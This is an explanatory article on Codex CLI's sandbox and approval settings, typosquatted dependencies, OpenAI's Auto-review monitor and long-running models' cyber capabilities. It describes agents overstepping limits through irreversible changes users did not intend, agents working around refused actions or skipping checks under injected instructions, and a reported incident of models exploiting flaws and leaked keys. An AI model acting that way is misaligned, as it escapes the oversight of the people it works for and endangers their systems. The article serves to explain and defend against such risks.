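Constant approval requests can make an agent less safe. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's approval prompts pushed Codex users into bad habits. Some switched to full access, which removes the sandbox. Some approved commands they didn't understand because they were inexperienced or tired. Others wrote rules that let far too many commands run outside the sandbox without approval.

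Such a rule matches the beginning of a command. A rule for `cargo test`, which tests a project written in Rust, covers a single kind of job. But in OpenAI's internal traffic, Trębacz and colleagues found "a sizable minority" of users who had allowed every command starting with `python`. A Python program can delete files, open connections and start other programs, so that rule removes most of the boundary's protection. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals. Since this happens at an AI lab, it probably happens elsewhere too.

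Matin's former company, Indent, sold a similar compromise for human staff: temporary access granted on request. Giving engineers permanent broad access instead saves everyone the trouble of asking, and Codex users who switch to full access are making the same choice. The two problems are similar, though Matin didn't draw this comparison in the talk, where he mentioned only that he had run a security company for about six years. Codex also has a rough equivalent of Indent's expiring access. According to OpenAI, a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. But a rule saved in a configuration file stays until someone removes it.

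### From three modes to separate settings

Codex CLI originally offered three levels of autonomy, which OpenAI set out in an early README:

- Suggest, the default, let the agent read files in the project but required approval for every edit and almost every command.
- Auto Edit also let it change files, but it still had to ask before running commands.
- Full Auto let it edit files and run commands without asking, with the network off and edits limited to the project folder and temporary files.

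Codex also showed a warning if someone started Auto Edit or Full Auto in a folder that Git wasn't tracking, where a bad edit would be harder to undo. According to the same README, Linux had no sandbox by default, and OpenAI recommended running Codex inside Docker there. By the time of Matin's talk, OpenAI had built a Linux sandbox, and Full Auto allowed pre-approved network calls.

Each of these modes fixed both what the agent could do and when it had to ask. OpenAI now separates the two. The sandbox mode sets the technical limits and can be `read-only`, `workspace-write` or `danger-full-access`. The approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. Under `on-request`, Codex asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, and under `never` it doesn't ask at all. A "granular" policy keeps some kinds of request and automatically rejects others.

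Because the sandbox and approval settings are separate, an agent running under `workspace-write` and `never` can work without interruption while the sandbox still confines its commands. This suits automated jobs that run overnight, when nobody is there to approve requests. The `--yolo` flag removes both the sandbox and the approvals, and OpenAI advises against using it.

The old `--full-auto` flag still existed in 2026, but its meaning had become unclear. In the early README, it meant that Codex never asked for approval. In March 2026, OpenAI gave it as an example of the Auto preset, which asks before going outside the project or using the network. OpenAI deprecated the flag in version 0.128.0. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, it had no effect in the interactive program by then, so its removal mattered mainly for `codex exec`, the command scripts use to run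 Codex unattended. OpenAI removed it from `codex exec` in version 0.147.0 and told users to write `--sandbox workspace-write` instead.

OpenAI also dropped the much more cautious `untrusted` policy, which ran only known-safe reading commands automatically and asked about the rest, even when the sandbox would have allowed them. Blake Crosley's *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* dates its removal to version 0.149.0, on 20 August 2026, and gives `on-request` as the replacement. Daniel Vaughan pointed out that the two policies aren't equivalent, since `on-request` allows routine edits inside the project without a prompt. A team that wants a person to approve particular commands, such as `git push`, which sends changes to a shared repository, has to write rules for them.

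OpenAI is also changing the sandbox setting. Its *Permissions* describes named profiles that combine file and network rules, which were still in beta in July 2026. They allow finer control than the three sandbox modes, but Codex doesn't normally use the two systems together. If an old `sandbox_mode` line remains in any configuration file Codex loads, Codex generally follows it and ignores the default profile. A developer could write a profile that hides password files, forget to delete the old line, and get no protection from the profile.

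### One task under the current settings

Suppose a developer asks Codex to add a feature to a project on their laptop. The agent tests the existing code, downloads a package it needs, and then tries to change a settings file in the developer's home folder.

OpenAI recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request` for project folders that Git tracks, and starting in `read-only` for those it doesn't. The table shows what happens to each step under the recommended settings for a tracked folder and under two alternatives, assuming the developer has written no special rules.

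| Step | `workspace-write`, `on-request` | `workspace-write`, `never` | `danger-full-access`, `never` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Runs without a prompt | Runs without a prompt | Runs without a prompt |
| Install a package from the internet | Asks the user | Fails | Runs without a prompt |
| Edit a file outside the project | Asks the user | Fails | Runs without a prompt |

The tests run without a prompt because they stay inside the sandbox. If one of them needed the network to contact a remote database, Codex would have to ask. The developer sees two prompts for the whole task, one for the package, because it is on the internet, and one for the settings file, because it is outside the workspace.

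A prompt to install a package deserves more attention than it will probably get. Once the developer approves a command, it can run outside the sandbox, and package installers often run scripts that come with the package. The developer may think they are only approving a download when they are also letting a stranger's program run with access to their files.

Besides limiting access to files and networks, Codex can ask before it uses a connected app to make a change, such as deleting a record. OpenAI requires approval for any action that the tool's maker has labelled destructive, so the check depends on that label being correct.

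### Why someone should still read the final change

The code an agent writes may be used outside the sandbox even if the agent never leaves it. Matin gave the example of a package that is "not as well known" or whose name is one character off. In typosquatting, attackers publish packages under misspelled names and wait for someone to install them by mistake. A coding agent could make the same mistake by writing `expres` instead of `express`, a popular package for building websites.

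The mistake may be a single line in the project's dependency file. Editing that file is ordinary work inside the workspace, so it needs no approval. If the agent then runs the package's code in the sandbox, there may be nothing worth stealing and no way to send anything out. The tests might pass too, because a malicious package can behave like the real one. Even a working sandbox protects only the machine the agent is using, so when someone merges the change, the package runs unprotected by it on a colleague's laptop or the company's servers, perhaps with access to customer records.

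Matin therefore wanted a person to review the finished change as well as risky operations along the way. He said language models were useful for helping with code review but "not a substitute" for human review. Models have since become better at reviewing code. OpenAI found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could explore the whole repository and run code. Many earlier attempts had shown the model little more than the changed lines, so it often couldn't see how a change affected the project's dependencies.

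Matin's example isn't a very good argument for human review, though. People are bad at noticing one wrong letter, especially when an agent has produced more code than they can comfortably read, a problem Matin raised. A program can compare names far more reliably. It makes sense to have software check the name first and leave the reviewer to judge whether the project needs the package at all and whether the change does what they asked for.

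Matin himself suggested such a check. Socket, a company that looks for vulnerable or suspicious packages, had released an experimental server that agents could query through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The agent sends a package's name and gets back risk scores.

A developer could put this check in either of two places. The agent could have Socket as a tool and consult it before installing a dependency, which lets it pick a better package while it is still working. But the agent may skip the check, either by mistake or because an injected instruction tells it to. Alternatively, the surrounding software could check every proposed dependency after the agent finishes and block any that fail. The agent can't skip that check, so it fits Matin's preference for system-level controls. A developer could reasonably use both, though neither guarantees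 that a package is safe, because a new malicious package may not yet have a bad score.

### Auto-review

In 2025, Matin thought model-based monitors were "not quite there yet", but he described how OpenAI used one in Operator, an agent that worked in a web browser. The monitor looked for potentially sensitive actions, and a person then reviewed them and decided whether to allow them.

In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, a feature that lets a model make the decision too. When it is turned on, Codex sends eligible approval requests to a second agent. In the example above, this agent would decide whether Codex could install the package and edit the settings file, and the developer might see no prompts. The tests would still run without review.

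OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it leaves the sandbox's limits unchanged. The reviewing agent sees the user's messages, the relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact action the first agent wants to take, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing information using read-only checks.

The reviewer weighs how dangerous an action is against how clearly the user asked for it. According to OpenAI, low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them, high-risk actions need enough authorisation from the user, and the reviewer always refuses critical ones. If the review breaks down or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

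When the reviewer refuses an action, the first agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach or ask the user. It isn't supposed to use a workaround to reach the same result. Three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. A user who disagrees can approve the refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too.

Trębacz and colleagues reported that, in an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer route four times and stopped to ask a person three times. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

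The reviewer's approval rate of about 99% shows that it rarely gets in the way, but is weak evidence of safety, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. In OpenAI's separate safety tests on artificial cases, the reviewer refused 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories of attack and 90.3% of cases in which the agent was overeager, for example by making an irreversible change the user hadn't intended. OpenAI says Auto-review can still make mistakes and doesn't guarantee security.

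This is mostly consistent with Matin's judgment of monitors. OpenAI still doesn't claim that a model can offer the certainty of a fixed rule, and Trębacz and colleagues wrote that Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". But OpenAI now keeps the sandbox and uses Auto-review to replace the person who approves actions outside it. That person may be approving the hundredth request of the day without reading it. Auto-review only has to do better than that person, or than a user who has given up on approvals and switched to full access. Matin had called human review one of the strongest safeguards, but OpenAI was now willing to do without it for these approvals.

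OpenAI still relies on fixed limits for its own staff. It turned on Auto-review for them but also used administrator settings to require the sandbox, so they can't avoid approval prompts by choosing full access. It lets a few harmless commands, such as viewing a list of pull requests, run outside the sandbox without review. By the end of April 2026, Auto-review accounted for most of the text that models processed in Codex's desktop app at OpenAI.

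Version 0.147.0 removed `--full-auto` and added an `--approve-for-me` flag that turns on Auto-review. Auto-review decides whether an action may cross the boundary, but it doesn't replace a person reading the finished change. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that in November OpenAI documented command rules that require fresh human approval. A company could use these rules for the few commands it never wants a model to approve.

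Trębacz and colleagues hope that agents will eventually deserve the same permissions as employees. They place this in the "far future" and add in a footnote that this might mean late 2026.

### Longer runs and the risk of cyberattacks

Auto-review is useful mainly because agents can now work for a long time without help, an ability Matin has also cited as a reason for concern. In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* covered OpenAI's warning that its next models might reach the second-highest risk level in its Preparedness Framework. GPT-5 had scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Matin told Axios that the "forcing function" was "the model's ability to work for extended periods of time".

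A model that can keep working for hours can try a very large number of passwords or possible weaknesses. Matin said of this kind of brute-force attack that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily". That is reasonable for simple attacks, because thousands of failed logins leave thousands of records, and ordinary security software can lock the account or raise an alarm.

The Hugging Face incident in 2026 makes this less reassuring. OpenAI's models combined previously unknown flaws with passwords and keys that had already leaked online, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. Logging in with a correct password doesn't produce a long list of failed guesses, and security software can't look for the signature of an unknown flaw. Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in August that the incident showed "we underestimated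 the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models".

The incident shows that long-running models can do more than guess repeatedly, so a defence that catches brute force covers only part of the danger Matin was describing. It doesn't refute Matin's claim, which was about brute force, and The Next Web doesn't report how quickly anyone noticed the intrusion. The claim also depends on what "defended environment" means. If it means a typical company with some security software, Matin was probably too optimistic, but if it excludes every place where an attack succeeds, the claim can't be wrong.

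A company that uses Codex defends itself partly by keeping records of what its agents do. OpenAI feeds Codex's logs to another AI agent, which compares a suspicious event with the user's original request and the approvals that followed, then passes its analysis to the security team. Customers can export similar logs, but the export is off by default, so a company has to turn it on before anything goes wrong.
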